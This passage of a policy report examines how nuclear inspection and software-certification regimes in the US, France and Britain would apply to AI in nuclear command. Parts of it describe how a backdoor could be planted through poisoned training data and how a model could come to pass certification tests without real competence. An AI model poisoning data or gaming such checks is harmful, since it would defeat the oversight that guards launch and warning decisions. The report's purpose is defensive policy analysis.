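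The reviews of the 1980s suggest that governments could publish more. In the middle of the Cold War, the Senate published the number of warning conferences, the cause of each serious alarm and a list of repairs, and kept the sensitive details for a classified version. Bowsher also divided his evidence into public and classified parts. Nothing comparable exists for the review that ended in 2024. A government using AI for missile warning could follow the older practice and publish how many false alerts its software raised in a year, how many went beyond the duty officers, and which of its reviewers' recommendations it carried out.

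Published figures like these help most in a country where somebody independent can challenge them. The Brooks committee could send auditors back to NORAD in the 1980s, and legislators could compare what the Pentagon had promised with what it had done. States without a strong legislature or a free press would find it harder to make even a thorough self-review credible. Berghofer accepts that Russia and China might not respond to Western openness at all, and that some states without nuclear weapons suspect that talk of reducing risk is a substitute for disarmament. A rival government would also have to take the figures on trust, because none of the American reviews gave foreigners a way to check them.

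## Routine inspection and software certification of US nuclear weapon systems

Panels like Jeane Kirkpatrick's have examined American nuclear command about once in a generation. In between, the armed services rely on two routine checks. Inspectors visit and grade the units that handle nuclear weapons, and engineers examine new software before a unit may use it. These checks show how a permanent inspection regime works and where it tends to fail, though neither was designed for AI. The Air Force, which operates the bombers and the land-based missiles, has published detailed rules for both checks.

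The rules start from four surety standards in the Department of Defense's *DOD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024). The military services must take measures to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, a deliberate launch without proper orders, an inadvertent launch, and unauthorised access to a weapon "by physical or digital means". The mention of digital means was added in December 2024, and the previous version of that standard required only adequate security. The new wording takes effect only as the services rewrite their own manuals. The department defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, not ruling it out. No treaty requires these standards, but everyone in the department has to follow them.

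### How a surety inspection works

The U.S. Air Force's *The Inspection System of the Department of the Air Force* (2023), last revised in July 2025, sets out the inspection procedure. Most inspectors come from the inspected unit's own major command, such as Air Force Global Strike Command. The Air Force Inspection Agency, a central body, supplies the deputy team leader and some certified inspectors. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body outside the Air Force, can send a second team to observe the first. All of these people belong to the Defense Department, and the lead inspectors serve the same command as the unit they are grading.

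The nuclear chapter of the current Air Force instruction gives no interval between inspections. It defers on many points to an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that the Joint Chiefs' instruction was unclassified but not available to the public.

Units usually know about the visit in advance. Inspectors send a draft schedule to the oversight teams at least 30 days ahead. At least 15 days ahead, they approve a list of what the unit will simulate rather than do for real. They may check some items remotely, for up to ten working days. Global Strike Command's supplement to the U.S. Air Force instruction adds visits without notice.

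On the base, inspectors mostly watch certified teams load a weapon, move it by convoy or make it safe, often using a training version. The inspectors choose which weapons to look at. They can stop a procedure if a senior officer steps in to help, because they want to know what the team can do alone. They also intervene if something becomes dangerous, and the team then gets no credit for the task. In security exercises, an opposing force attacks the storage area. If the attackers reach a simulated weapon, the inspectors may have the guards try to take it back.

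The part of the inspection closest to nuclear command covers launch orders. Missile crews work through preparation, execution and termination in a simulator. Command post controllers must handle a launch order, relay messages and report the status of their forces. If no simulator is available, inspectors set a scenario-based written test with a pass mark of 90 per cent. Inspectors also audit the crews' checklists and the records of launch codes, and confirm that the unit uses only software, cables and testers that the Air Force has certified for nuclear work. This last check should therefore reveal an AI tool secretly installed on a certified system.

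Inspectors rate each area, then rate the whole unit as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The instruction's examples of critical failures cover both parts of the "always/never" requirement. They include launching a weapon after an order to stop and failing to launch one when ordered.

Inspectors may not mark a unit down for a danger that depends on a further event that might never happen. This rule is fair to crews, who should answer for what they did, but it would keep inspectors from grading the main worry about a trained model, which is how it will behave in an event that has not happened yet. The Air Force would have to judge that earlier, when it certifies the software.

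The Air Force also holds an initial inspection before a unit receives a new or modified weapon system. The result is either "ready" or "not ready", judged against criteria that the command and the programme's specialists write for that system. This inspection would be a natural place to examine a new AI component together with the people who will use it.

### What happens after a failure

When a unit fails, the service must tell the responsible assistant secretary of defence within 24 hours. If the fault is simple, the inspectors can test the unit again on the spot, but the report still shows the original failure. Otherwise they return within 90 days.

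A failing grade does not necessarily take a unit off duty. In December 2008 the missile wing at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming failed an inspection with "deficiencies in several areas", but the Air Force kept it certified for its mission, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Missile Wing to Redo Inspection* reported. According to the magazine, about a dozen inspectors returned for three days the following March, looked only at the weak areas and passed the wing. Suspending a missile wing would affect the country's deterrent, so commanders have a strong reason to keep it on duty while it fixes the faults. They would face the same pressure to keep using a faulty AI model if crews depended on it and had no practised alternative.

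The public could follow that case because the Air Force confirmed the grade. The Federation of American Scientists reported that even pass-or-fail results have been secret since 2017. Outsiders can therefore no longer tell whether anyone fails an inspection, though Congress can still ask for the results.

### Minot: a chain of checks that nobody carried out

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber that was to fly them to Louisiana to be retired. Six of the missiles still had nuclear warheads. The bomber sat parked overnight and flew south the next day, and nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours. The rules required several groups to check for warheads, including the storage, transport and flight crews, but each group skipped the check or did only part of it.

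The missiles were supposed to pass several independent checks, but each group seems to have assumed that the previous one had done its job. The ship report of 2026 similarly passed through a series of readers who trusted it because it had already reached them. Adding another human approval to an AI system will not help much if the new approver relies on the earlier ones.

The transfer also suggests that the two-person rule is not enough on its own. A U.S. Air Force instruction, since replaced, describes the rule's purpose as preventing anyone acting alone from carrying out an incorrect or unauthorised procedure on a weapon. At Minot, other people were always present. The rule is good at stopping one person with bad intentions, but much weaker when a group shares a mistaken belief.

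In 2008, after a second scandal, over missile parts sent to Taiwan by mistake, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's two most senior leaders. The Air Force also made inspections stricter, and by the end of the year Minot's bomb wing and the missile wing at Malmstrom, in Montana, had failed, as had F.E. Warren. These failures may reflect the new standard more than any decline in the units. In 2009 the Air Force created Global Strike Command to take charge of its nuclear forces.

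A permanent task force of the Defense Science Board, led by the retired general Larry Welch, examined the inspections themselves. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the task force believed inspectors should only assess whether a wing is ready for its mission, not teach it as well. An inspector who has coached a unit will find it harder to fail that unit. The task force also asked leaders to make clear what each kind of inspection was for.

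To make its inspectors more consistent, the Air Force held its first standard training course for them in February 2009, with 18 people attending, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That summer it formed a central core team (DefenceTalk, *Air Force Officials Establish Core Team for Nuclear Surety Inspections*, 2009). The team would support 10 to 14 inspections a year across all the nuclear commands, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuke Checks Get New Team*.

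### Malmstrom: cheating on the way to a perfect score

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test. Investigators had discovered the cheating during a drug investigation. The Air Force took 92 officers off launch duty, nearly half of the base's launch crews, and later removed nine officers from leadership posts.

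The pass mark was 90 per cent, and most of the officers could probably have reached it without cheating. But their commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, so anything below 100 felt like a failure. During its 2009 reforms, the Air Force had promised "unwavering standards of perfection". Five years later, Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said the demand for perfection had created a climate of stress and fear.

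Surety inspectors visited Malmstrom in August 2013, when the wing failed because of a security exercise, and returned that autumn for the retest. Neither visit exposed the officers' cheating on tests, and inspectors who see excellent scores have little reason to ask how the officers got them.

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an external review of the nuclear forces and announced the results in November 2014. The problems he listed included micromanagement and too much inspection. The reviewers also found that the crews maintaining 450 missiles at three bases shared a single set of tools for attaching warheads, which they sent from base to base by courier. Years of strict inspections had not fixed this, presumably because a base could pass as long as the tools arrived in time.

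Reviewers in 2008 wanted tougher inspections, while reviewers in 2014 thought there was too much inspection. Both could be right. The forces needed inspectors who would find serious faults, but frequent visits and a demand for perfection taught units to prepare for inspections and hide small mistakes. For AI, the most useful information often comes from small mistakes, such as software mislabelling a harmless object. Operators who notice these mistakes will not report them if the report counts against their unit.

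The Air Force made the monthly tests pass-fail, which removed the reward for a perfect score. Under the current Air Force instruction, general knowledge tests can supplement a realistic scenario but cannot replace it, and units should "focus on the mission, not the inspection". Congress's auditors reported in 2016 that the Pentagon had a process for tracking the recommendations of the 2014 reviews, but found in 2017 that it still needed better ways to monitor progress and manage risk. Counting completed recommendations is easier than showing that officers have become more willing to admit mistakes.

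### How the Air Force certifies software

Inspectors on a base can confirm that a program is on the approved list, but they do not examine its code. The code is examined earlier, under the U.S. Air Force manual *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised in 2022).

The manual focuses on "critical signals", the actions or messages that help ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again. These include the code that unlocks a warhead, the command that starts a missile's motor and the command that cancels an earlier step. Every signal that brings a weapon closer to use must begin with a deliberate act by an authorised person. The programme office traces each such signal from that act to the weapon, listing every component along the way and how it could affect the signal.

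Software that could create or alter a critical signal needs the strictest examination, a nuclear safety cross-check analysis. It has six main steps:

1. The programme office chooses an organisation to check the software, and the Air Force Safety Center approves the choice. The checkers cannot belong to the same company as the developers. If both are government bodies, they may share a superior only at the level of a major command or an agency head.
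2. The checkers turn the surety standards into detailed requirements and write their own tests for each one. Some of the tests look for sabotage, on the assumption that a developer may have acted maliciously.
3. They read the source code and run the program on the real hardware or a proven equivalent.
4. They report errors without revealing which test found them. Reports of suspected sabotage go straight to the Safety Center.
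5. They rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with what the developer delivered.
6. The Air Force adds the approved version to a master list, and units may use only that version.

After their work is done, checkers cannot join the development team for at least three years. They also sign agreements not to disclose their methods, because a developer who knew the tests could write software that passed them and still contained a fault.

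Less critical components get a lighter independent evaluation that does not look for sabotage. If a change should not affect nuclear functions, the developer may run the tests, focusing on the connections with critical software.

The manual also restricts software design. A program cannot rewrite its own instructions. It must require two distinct human actions before a final launch or release signal, but one action must be enough to cancel. Designers should avoid any system that readies a weapon unless someone stops it. Developers cannot send frequent automatic updates to critical software, because the updates would bypass the independent checkers.

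### Which parts of nuclear command the rules reach

The U.S. Air Force manual covers software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. It also covers certain test equipment, and other software that connects directly to any of these systems. In practice, this means the systems from the bomber or launch control centre to the weapon. The manual is less clear about whether it covers the networks that carry an order there from Washington. The Navy must certify its own systems under the same four standards.

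The manual does not name early-warning or decision-support software. The Space Force does inspect missile warning every 36 months, under the same U.S. Air Force instruction that governs surety inspections, but it inspects for readiness. Its inspectors assess whether the mission has the training, equipment and people it needs. These inspections do not require an independent team to read the code. The Department of Defense refers the safety of nuclear command and control to a separate, classified directive, so stricter rules may exist that outsiders cannot see.

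The manual explicitly exempts the software that plans a bomber's mission from nuclear safety certification, because an operator enters the target into the weapon system and the manual treats that entry as the human decision. This made sense when planning software mainly did calculations for people who had already chosen the target. If an AI tool recommended the target and a tired officer typed it in, the manual would still count the typing as human intent.

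The rules for navigation are more demanding and would suit missile warning better. A weapon system may combine two independent sources of navigation data, such as a radar and an inertial sensor. Each source may then be exempt from the independent evaluation, but the software that merges them would probably need the full cross-check, because a mistake in it could defeat both sources. An AI model that merged satellite and radar warnings would pose the same risk, so the Air Force could require a cross-check for it too.

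Under the public rules, the strictest examination applies where trained models are least likely to be used. It does not cover most of the uses that officials and contractors discuss, which are in warning, planning and intelligence.

### If the software were a trained model

The manual has no rules for machine learning, so readers would have to infer how it applies to a trained model. The model would probably count as software, because the manual's definition of software includes data files and outside parameters that affect how a weapon system operates. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, fit that description.

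If the Air Force extended the manual to a model that sorts objects tracked by satellites and radars into missiles and everything else, the checkers would struggle to apply its requirement that all source code be "intelligible and easily audited". The program that runs the model might be a few thousand lines of C, and could pass. But the model's behaviour would come from perhaps millions of weights, which nobody can read as instructions.

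Using a neural network would weaken the search for sabotage most. The manual recommends looking for hidden or unused code by confirming that the tests run every statement in the program. This would reveal very little about a typical neural network, because almost every weight takes part in almost every calculation. Someone could tamper with the training data to teach the model to ignore one unusual pattern of tracks, and the checkers would find this only if they happened to try that pattern. They would have to examine the training data as closely as they now examine code, and establish who supplied, labelled and changed it.

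Specifications would need replacing too. In an ordinary program, a requirement such as "alert only if two sensors agree" leads to particular lines of code, but nothing in a trained model corresponds so neatly to "recognise a missile". The requirements would have to describe the model's behaviour: which kinds of object it must tell apart, the numerical limits on its error rate for each, and the conditions in which the certificate holds. They should also state what the model must do outside those conditions, which might be to show the raw data without a verdict.

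Checking updates to an AI model would take far more work than checking updates to an ordinary program. If an ordinary program mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine's missile, as the radar did in October 1979, an engineer might add a rule for rocket bodies, and the checkers could trace which functions it touched. Retraining a model on more rocket bodies to correct the same mistake could shift weights throughout the network, and the model might then dismiss a real missile on a similar path. Because the checkers could not test only the part that had changed, they would have to treat every retrained model as new software and repeat all the tests.

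Realistic test data would be the hardest requirement to meet. With so few real attacks to learn from, developers and checkers would both have to use simulations. If they used the same simulator and its decoys were too easy to recognise, the model would learn to rely on that flaw and still pass the test. The checkers would therefore need their own simulator and recordings of real launches, and would have to keep both from the developers.

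The existing ban on sharing tests is a good start, because machine-learning engineers also withhold some of their data to check whether a model has learned the subject or only the examples. Malmstrom's officers had the answers in advance, so their scores stopped measuring what they knew. Something similar can happen to a model without any dishonesty. Developers learn a little about the tests each time a version is rejected, and after enough attempts they may produce a model that does well on those tests and not much else. The checkers would need new tests for each round.

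Several of the current controls would still work, some with extensions:

- Version control and the bit-by-bit comparison would still prove that a unit was running the approved file. Rebuilding the file would be harder, since the checkers would need the training data, the settings and possibly the same hardware to get an identical result.
- Access control and the two-person rule could prevent one person from altering the weights. They would have to cover the training data as well, including any that a contractor held.
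- The ban on programs that rewrite themselves would allow a model with fixed weights. It would exclude one that kept learning while in service.
- Restricted functions would matter more than before. Critical software may not take commands or data from software that receives frequent updates, although it may send status information the other way. A model behind such a one-way link could watch a launch system but could not send it anything.
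- The requirement for human action before launch would also remain useful, provided that the people involved could see some evidence that had not passed through the model.

Other rules would keep most commercial models away from critical signals. Developers may use a commercial program only if they can review all of its source code, and components that affect critical signals cannot run on general-purpose computers. However, a programme office can apply for a deviation from any requirement, so these rules are not an absolute ban.

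Some engineers might object that such strict rules would also keep out useful software, such as a model that raised fewer false alarms than the program it replaced. For launch systems, the loss seems small, because ordinary code can pass a command reliably and it is hard to see what a trained model would add. The objection is stronger for missile warning, because trained models are often better at tasks like sorting ambiguous tracks. A reasonable compromise would be to let the model highlight tracks for an officer while an ordinary certified program kept control of the alert.

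A one-way link would not stop an officer from reading the model's assessment and acting on it, so surety inspectors would still be needed. They already test crews in simulators, and could add false AI assessments to some scenarios without telling the crew which ones. An officer who accepted a false warning could then explain why it was convincing. Given the exam cheating at Malmstrom, the Air Force should use those answers to improve the software and the training, and keep them out of the officer's promotion file.

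## Ethics committees and nuclear inspectors in France and the United Kingdom

American surety inspectors and software checkers examine whether a system meets its requirements. Their rules give them little occasion to ask whether a machine should do the job at all. The French and British defence ministries have ethics committees that can raise this question about AI. Both countries also have nuclear inspectors, who can enter places that the ethics committees cannot. The two groups do not seem to work together on AI in either country.

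### France's Defence Ethics Committee

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, created the Defence Ethics Committee in July 2019 and launched its work in January 2020. Her order, the Bulletin officiel des armées' *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), gives it 18 members. The president must come from outside the ministry's active staff, and the vice-president is a senior general. Six other members are outside experts. The chief of the defence staff, the head of the procurement agency and the ministry's top administrator together nominate eight, so the officials who buy and use new weapons nominate nearly half of the committee that advises on them. The minister appoints all members for three years, renewable once.

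The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du Comité d'éthique de la défense* includes a neurologist, a historian, a former bank chairman and a fighter pilot. One member, Michel Gostiaux, used to design future ballistic missile and submarine systems and now runs the procurement agency's nuclear, biological and chemical unit. At least one member would therefore know what to ask about AI in a nuclear weapon system.

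The minister and the three nominating officials can refer questions to France's defence ethics committee, and its president can open a study without being asked. Members with the necessary clearance may see any classified information their work requires. Parly (2020), in *Lancement du comité d’éthique de la Défense*, told members that they all had clearance or would soon receive it, and could question anyone they liked. Seven members form a technical section that prepares the cases. The full committee meets in private and sends its opinion to the minister, who decides whether to publish it.

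Bernard Pêcheur, a retired senior judge and the committee's president since its creation, described this work to parliament in December 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025), the committee had delivered seven opinions by then, all of them public. Pêcheur explained that the minister had not created the committee to punish misconduct. Parly had likewise told the members that she did not want them to revisit the past or the present. Her order also excludes questions directly linked to conducting operations. The committee could study how analysts should use chatbots, but it probably could not investigate an incident like the false report on the Chinese ship.

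### What the committee recommends on AI

France's Comité d'éthique de la défense delivered its opinion on AI in January 2025, after hearing civilian and military witnesses and visiting units that develop or use the technology. Its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* contains nine principles and twelve recommendations, none of which mentions nuclear weapons or deterrence.

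Much of the advice would still suit nuclear command. The committee wants the forces to use an AI system only for defined purposes it has been tested for, and to repeat the checks as the system and its uses change. It recommends training the model on data the forces control, and studying how people work with the system under realistic conditions, including when parts of it have failed. Operators should learn to recognise when its output is degraded or corrupted, and stay able to do the job without it. They should also record the errors they find and the circumstances of each.

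The opinion lists eleven kinds of military use, several of which could inform a nuclear decision, including intelligence analysis, surveillance and planning. One example is software that sorts underwater sounds so that the navy's acoustic analysts, known as "golden ears", can concentrate on the important ones. France keeps most of its nuclear weapons on submarines, whose crews depend on such analysts to avoid detection. The opinion does not indicate whether the software is meant for these crews.

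The committee treats an officer's doubt about a machine's result as legitimate, even when it comes from intuition, and says that an officer who is unsure should check whenever possible. Petrov did roughly this in 1983. But in the same opinion, the committee also says that a decision aid should be robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" when leaders are overloaded and have to act quickly. This may make sense for a ship's captain facing a swarm of drones, but a ready-made answer would encourage automation bias in a president with a few minutes to judge a missile warning. A nuclear version of the opinion would have to specify which advice takes priority.

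At the December hearing a deputy, José Gonzalez, asked whether the committee had identified "cognitive red lines" beyond which a person no longer controls the decision. Pêcheur answered that AI must never go beyond the limits its programmers set, but he did not name a red line. He said human responsibility rests on commanders' judgement and their duty to report to their superiors. It could not depend on a simple "red button", he added, because operations might move too fast for anyone to press it.

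The committee also wants lawyers to review AI throughout a weapon system's life. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal. But when France ratified the protocol in 2001, it declared that the rules apply only to conventional weapons. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems, so a nuclear AI system could escape legal scrutiny under both the protocol and the Act.

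### The inspector who reports to the President

A separate French official has direct access to the nuclear command system. The Bulletin officiel des armées' *Décret n° 2007-1107 relatif à l’inspection des armements nucléaires* (2007) gives the inspection of nuclear weapons to a general who works directly under the President. The inspector verifies what French law calls "government control" of the deterrent, which has three parts:

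- Control of engagement means that the President can order a launch at any time, and that nobody can use the weapons without an order from the President or a lawful successor.
- Control of conformity means that the forces' posture follows the President's instructions.
- Control of integrity means that the weapons and supporting equipment are intact and protected against hostile acts and leaks.

The first part closely resembles the American "always/never" requirement. For the first two parts, only the inspector has a direct and permanent power of inspection, which covers the organisation, procedures, technical equipment and communication links. If an AI component helped to carry or check a launch order, the inspector could presumably examine it without an invitation. For the third part, the inspector's authority extends to any organisation that helps build or maintain the equipment, which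 might include a contractor that trained a model.

The inspector also gives an opinion on the control systems while officials are still designing them, and can propose changes. Every ministry's inspectors and auditors in this field must send the inspector their reports. But the decree requires no public report and leaves important details, including the list of protected equipment, to unpublished orders. It also doesn't let the inspector shut a system down; the inspector can only bring a problem to the President, who has that power.

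It is less clear whether the inspector could examine an AI tool that summarises intelligence for the President during a crisis. The tool would not carry a launch order, but it could affect the decision to give one. The ethics committee could study the tool, but the committee reports to the minister. Presidents have made decisions about nuclear forces in a special council, according to the Ministère des Armées' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, and the committee's advice might never reach that council unless the minister took it there.

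### Britain's ethics panel

The British equivalent is less formal. The Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021 to advise on, scrutinise and challenge its AI policies. The panel is not a formal board and makes no decisions. For most of its history, the ministry's second most senior civil servant has chaired it, so an official who helps run the department has led its outside critics.

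According to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), the panel's members in January 2024 included an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, a professor of applied ethics and an officer on exchange at the Pentagon's AI office, who attended in a personal capacity. Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty provision on new weapons, was also a member. The minutes show that Moyes and three other outside members missed that month's meeting.

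The panel is supposed to meet several times a year. It held its tenth meeting on 19 February 2025 and its eleventh on 4 December, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). A gap of more than nine months is long in a field where a model can become outdated within a year.

In 2023, a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel told the House of Lords that a 90-minute session "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues (Drone Wars, *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*, 2023). Until then, the panel had only commented on drafts that the ministry sent it. The member also thought the ministry could be more open about the panel's processes and records.

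The Ministry of Defence has since published minutes with some passages redacted. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023), from a meeting that April, omits even the name of a draft policy on which the members were commenting. The January 2024 minutes are marked "OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE", which falls within the lowest of Britain's three classification levels. There is no public sign that the outside members see nuclear secrets.

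### JSP 936

Ministry of Defence staff in the United Kingdom must follow Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It is internal policy, not an Act of Parliament, and no treaty requires it. Part 1, the ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), is meant to help the ministry adopt AI quickly while assuring Parliament and the public that it is doing so safely. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI rules, lists the policy's five principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm.

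The directive also covers safety, security and assurance, meaning the evidence that a system will work as intended. People working with AI must have suitable qualifications and experience, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Principles into Practice*, a guide produced with the ministry's research laboratory. Each major defence organisation has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, the UK Defence Journal reported. Project teams therefore have someone to answer to, but that officer works for the same organisation. The American rules for critical nuclear software require checkers to be much more independent of developers.

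Part 2 contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risks. The toolkit is not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, so outsiders can read the principles but not the questions that a project team must answer. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in 2026 and found practical problems in turning them into assurance, according to the aggregator PulseAugur.

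The directive has at least reached an organisation with nuclear responsibilities. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) lists the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency, which buys and supports Britain's submarines, as two of the frontrunners in applying it. Both were due to brief the panel on their experience. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are deployed on submarines, but the agency also has many ordinary uses for AI, such as predicting when a pump will fail, so its inclusion does not show that the panel has discussed nuclear command.

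### The nuclear regulator and the Lords

The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator has much more power than the panel but covers a different subject. It belongs to the Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal safety watchdog, and oversees submarine reactors and the nuclear weapons programme, parts of which are exempt from civilian safety law. Its staff can inspect sites, demand improvements and order unsafe work to stop. The ministry published the regulator's annual reports for about ten years, then stopped, citing national security.

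The regulator is mainly concerned with accidents that injure people or release radiation. If AI software helped to control a submarine's reactor or a crane lifting a warhead, the inspectors would have an obvious reason to examine it. A software error that led the prime minister to believe missiles were on their way could do far more damage, but a safety regulator does not normally deal with that risk.

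In December 2023 a House of Lords committee addressed nuclear command directly in *Proceed with Caution*, its report on AI in weapons. The report urged the government to work faster towards an international agreement and described a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications as a key element. The committee accepted that AI might improve early warning and protect the network against cyberattack. It was more worried that AI would leave leaders less time to decide, that an enemy could hack a system or poison its training data, and that people might mistake a statistical correlation for a fact.

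The Lords committee had questioned the responsible officials in public, and a UK Parliament transcript lists the procurement minister, a senior general and Paul Lincoln, the civil servant who chaired the ethics panel, as witnesses at one hearing. But the committee cannot make the government accept its advice. The government had already promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, and it published its response to the committee's report in February 2024. The ministry has also said that research into the risks of AI is under way. This is a reasonable first step, but it leaves open which uses the ministry would rule out and who would check.

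### The four bodies compared

| | French ethics committee | French nuclear inspector | British ethics panel | British nuclear safety regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The minister | Not specified in the decree; the inspector is a general directly under the President | The ministry, with an official in the chair | The ministry |
| What secrets they may see | Whatever a study requires, with clearance | Those of launch control and the equipment behind it | Some sensitive papers; no public sign of nuclear secrets | Those needed to judge reactor and weapon safety |
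| Can they inspect? | No, though members visit units | Yes, at any time | No | Yes |
| Can they stop a system? | No | Not under the decree, but the President can | No | They can halt unsafe work |
| What they publish | Seven opinions, each with the minister's consent | Nothing that the decree requires | Minutes with passages removed | No recent annual reports |

The two ethics bodies, which publish some of their work, have no right to inspect anything. Inspections fall to the two nuclear bodies, which publish almost nothing. The public can read thoughtful French advice on military AI without learning whether anyone has applied it to nuclear forces. The French ethics committee comes closest to combining access with publication, because its members can obtain clearance and it has published every opinion so far.

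The bodies also differ in how easily a government could abolish them. A presidential decree established the inspector's powers, and a minister's order created the French committee. Both are domestic law, but a new minister could change the order fairly easily. The British panel is the least protected, since the ministry could stop calling meetings.

### Do ethics committees restrain anyone?

Critics of such committees argue that they make a policy look respectable without changing it. The French committee's work on autonomous weapons supports this view. At the launch in January 2020, Parly said that France would never leave a decision of life or death to a fully autonomous machine, and in the same speech asked the members to study the question. In 2021 the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie des systèmes d’armes létaux* found the government's refusal indisputably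 right. The refusal may have been right, but the opinion did not restrain the government, because it endorsed a decision the government had already made.

In its AI opinion, the committee also supports wider military use of AI. It opposes ruling out any research in advance, because French forces need to know what an enemy might use, and it warns that long European regulations could leave France dependent on other countries' AI. In Britain, the panel's purposes are partly about reputation. Its terms of reference (Ministry of Defence, 2020) include showing British values abroad and keeping the trust of industry, as well as guiding responsible innovation.

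The main reply is that advice is most useful early, before engineers have built anything or the ministry has signed a contract. A committee that helps write the requirements may never need to stop a project. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes how the unit helped design the panel alongside the ministry's ethical principles. The unit wanted ethics considered throughout a system's life, starting with procurement. The panel commented on draft principles and policy, and its members heard from the organisations applying JSP 936 several months before the November 2024 version came out.

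The French opinion of 2021 approved an existing refusal and set conditions for weapons with some autonomy. One condition is that a system must not take lethal initiatives that would change the limits within which it operates. An engineer can turn such a condition into a specification and test it. The condition resembles the American ban on nuclear software that rewrites its own instructions.

The critics have the better case so far on the public evidence, mainly because outsiders cannot test the reply. They would need to compare drafts from before and after a meeting to know whether the British panel changed a requirement. The ministry could settle much of the argument by publishing both drafts, or at least a list of the suggestions it accepted and rejected.

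### What a committee for nuclear AI would need

Suppose a government wants a language model to summarise missile warnings and intelligence for its head of state. Under current French rules, the ethics committee would consider the plan only if the minister or another official referred it, or if the committee's president learned of it and opened a study. The British panel would consider it only if the ministry put it on the agenda. A committee for nuclear-related AI would first need a rule requiring officials to notify it of any such plan before they choose a supplier. The rule should cover intelligence and planning tools as well as launch systems.

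Some members would need clearance for nuclear secrets, and the group as a whole would need to understand both machine learning and how nuclear decisions are made. Most members should not owe their careers to the people proposing the system. This would be difficult in a small field where most experts have worked for the government or its contractors. However, members could serve a single long term and agree not to work for either for some years afterwards.

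The committee could send questions to a nuclear inspector with the right of entry and receive the answers in a classified report, without having to carry out inspections itself. In the example above, the members might ask how often officers disagreed with the summary during exercises, and whether they still had the raw warnings on their screens. The French inspector already receives other inspectors' reports and could probably answer such questions if the President agreed. Britain would have to give the job to someone, because its nuclear safety regulator does not ordinarily examine the quality of advice to a prime minister. The UK AI Security Institute could test the underlying model, but it would need nuclear specialists to explain what would make an answer dangerous.

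Giving the committee a veto would be harder to justify, because voters cannot remove its members and arguing over the legality of a warning tool during a crisis could be dangerous. A power to delay seems more sensible. Except in an emergency, the government could not put a system into service until the head of government had answered the committee's objections in writing, with reasons for any decision to overrule it. The committee would then publish its opinion and the reply, with the secret parts in a separate annex, as Senators Hart and Goldwater did after the false alarms of 1980.

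### India and the other nuclear-armed states

In October 2024 India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework, a testing standard with guidelines for the armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging a military AI system, which would be useful to an auditor. But India presented it as guidance for the armed forces in general, and a nuclear version would need much stricter limits on error. Someone independent would also have to apply it, because a developer that assesses its own system can satisfy almost any set of principles.

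Very little is public about equivalent bodies in China, Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Some of these states may have secret internal reviewers. Su and colleagues note that the term "nuclear command, control and communications" has no shared definition. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the infrastructure for planning and decision-making. Two governments could therefore both promise an ethics review of AI in "nuclear command" and mean different things.

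Chinese experts have discussed some of the same risks in public. Su and colleagues cite Lu Chuanying, a scholar formerly at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who warned in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could complicate decisions and make people doubt the system's advice in an emergency. A Chinese ethics committee would have good reason to consider that warning, but there is no public information on which body, if any, is responsible for doing so.

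## AI safety institutes and access to military systems

An ethics committee can ask whether a model is reliable enough for nuclear work, but it has no laboratory to test it. Britain and the United States have civilian AI safety institutes that can test models, though they have no authority over defence systems. Their experience is still useful because a military tester would need many of the same skills and face some of the same obstacles.

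### Testing by permission

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, inside a civilian department. The institute describes itself as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 advanced systems, including tests of their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute tests models before and after release and gives its findings to the developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards.

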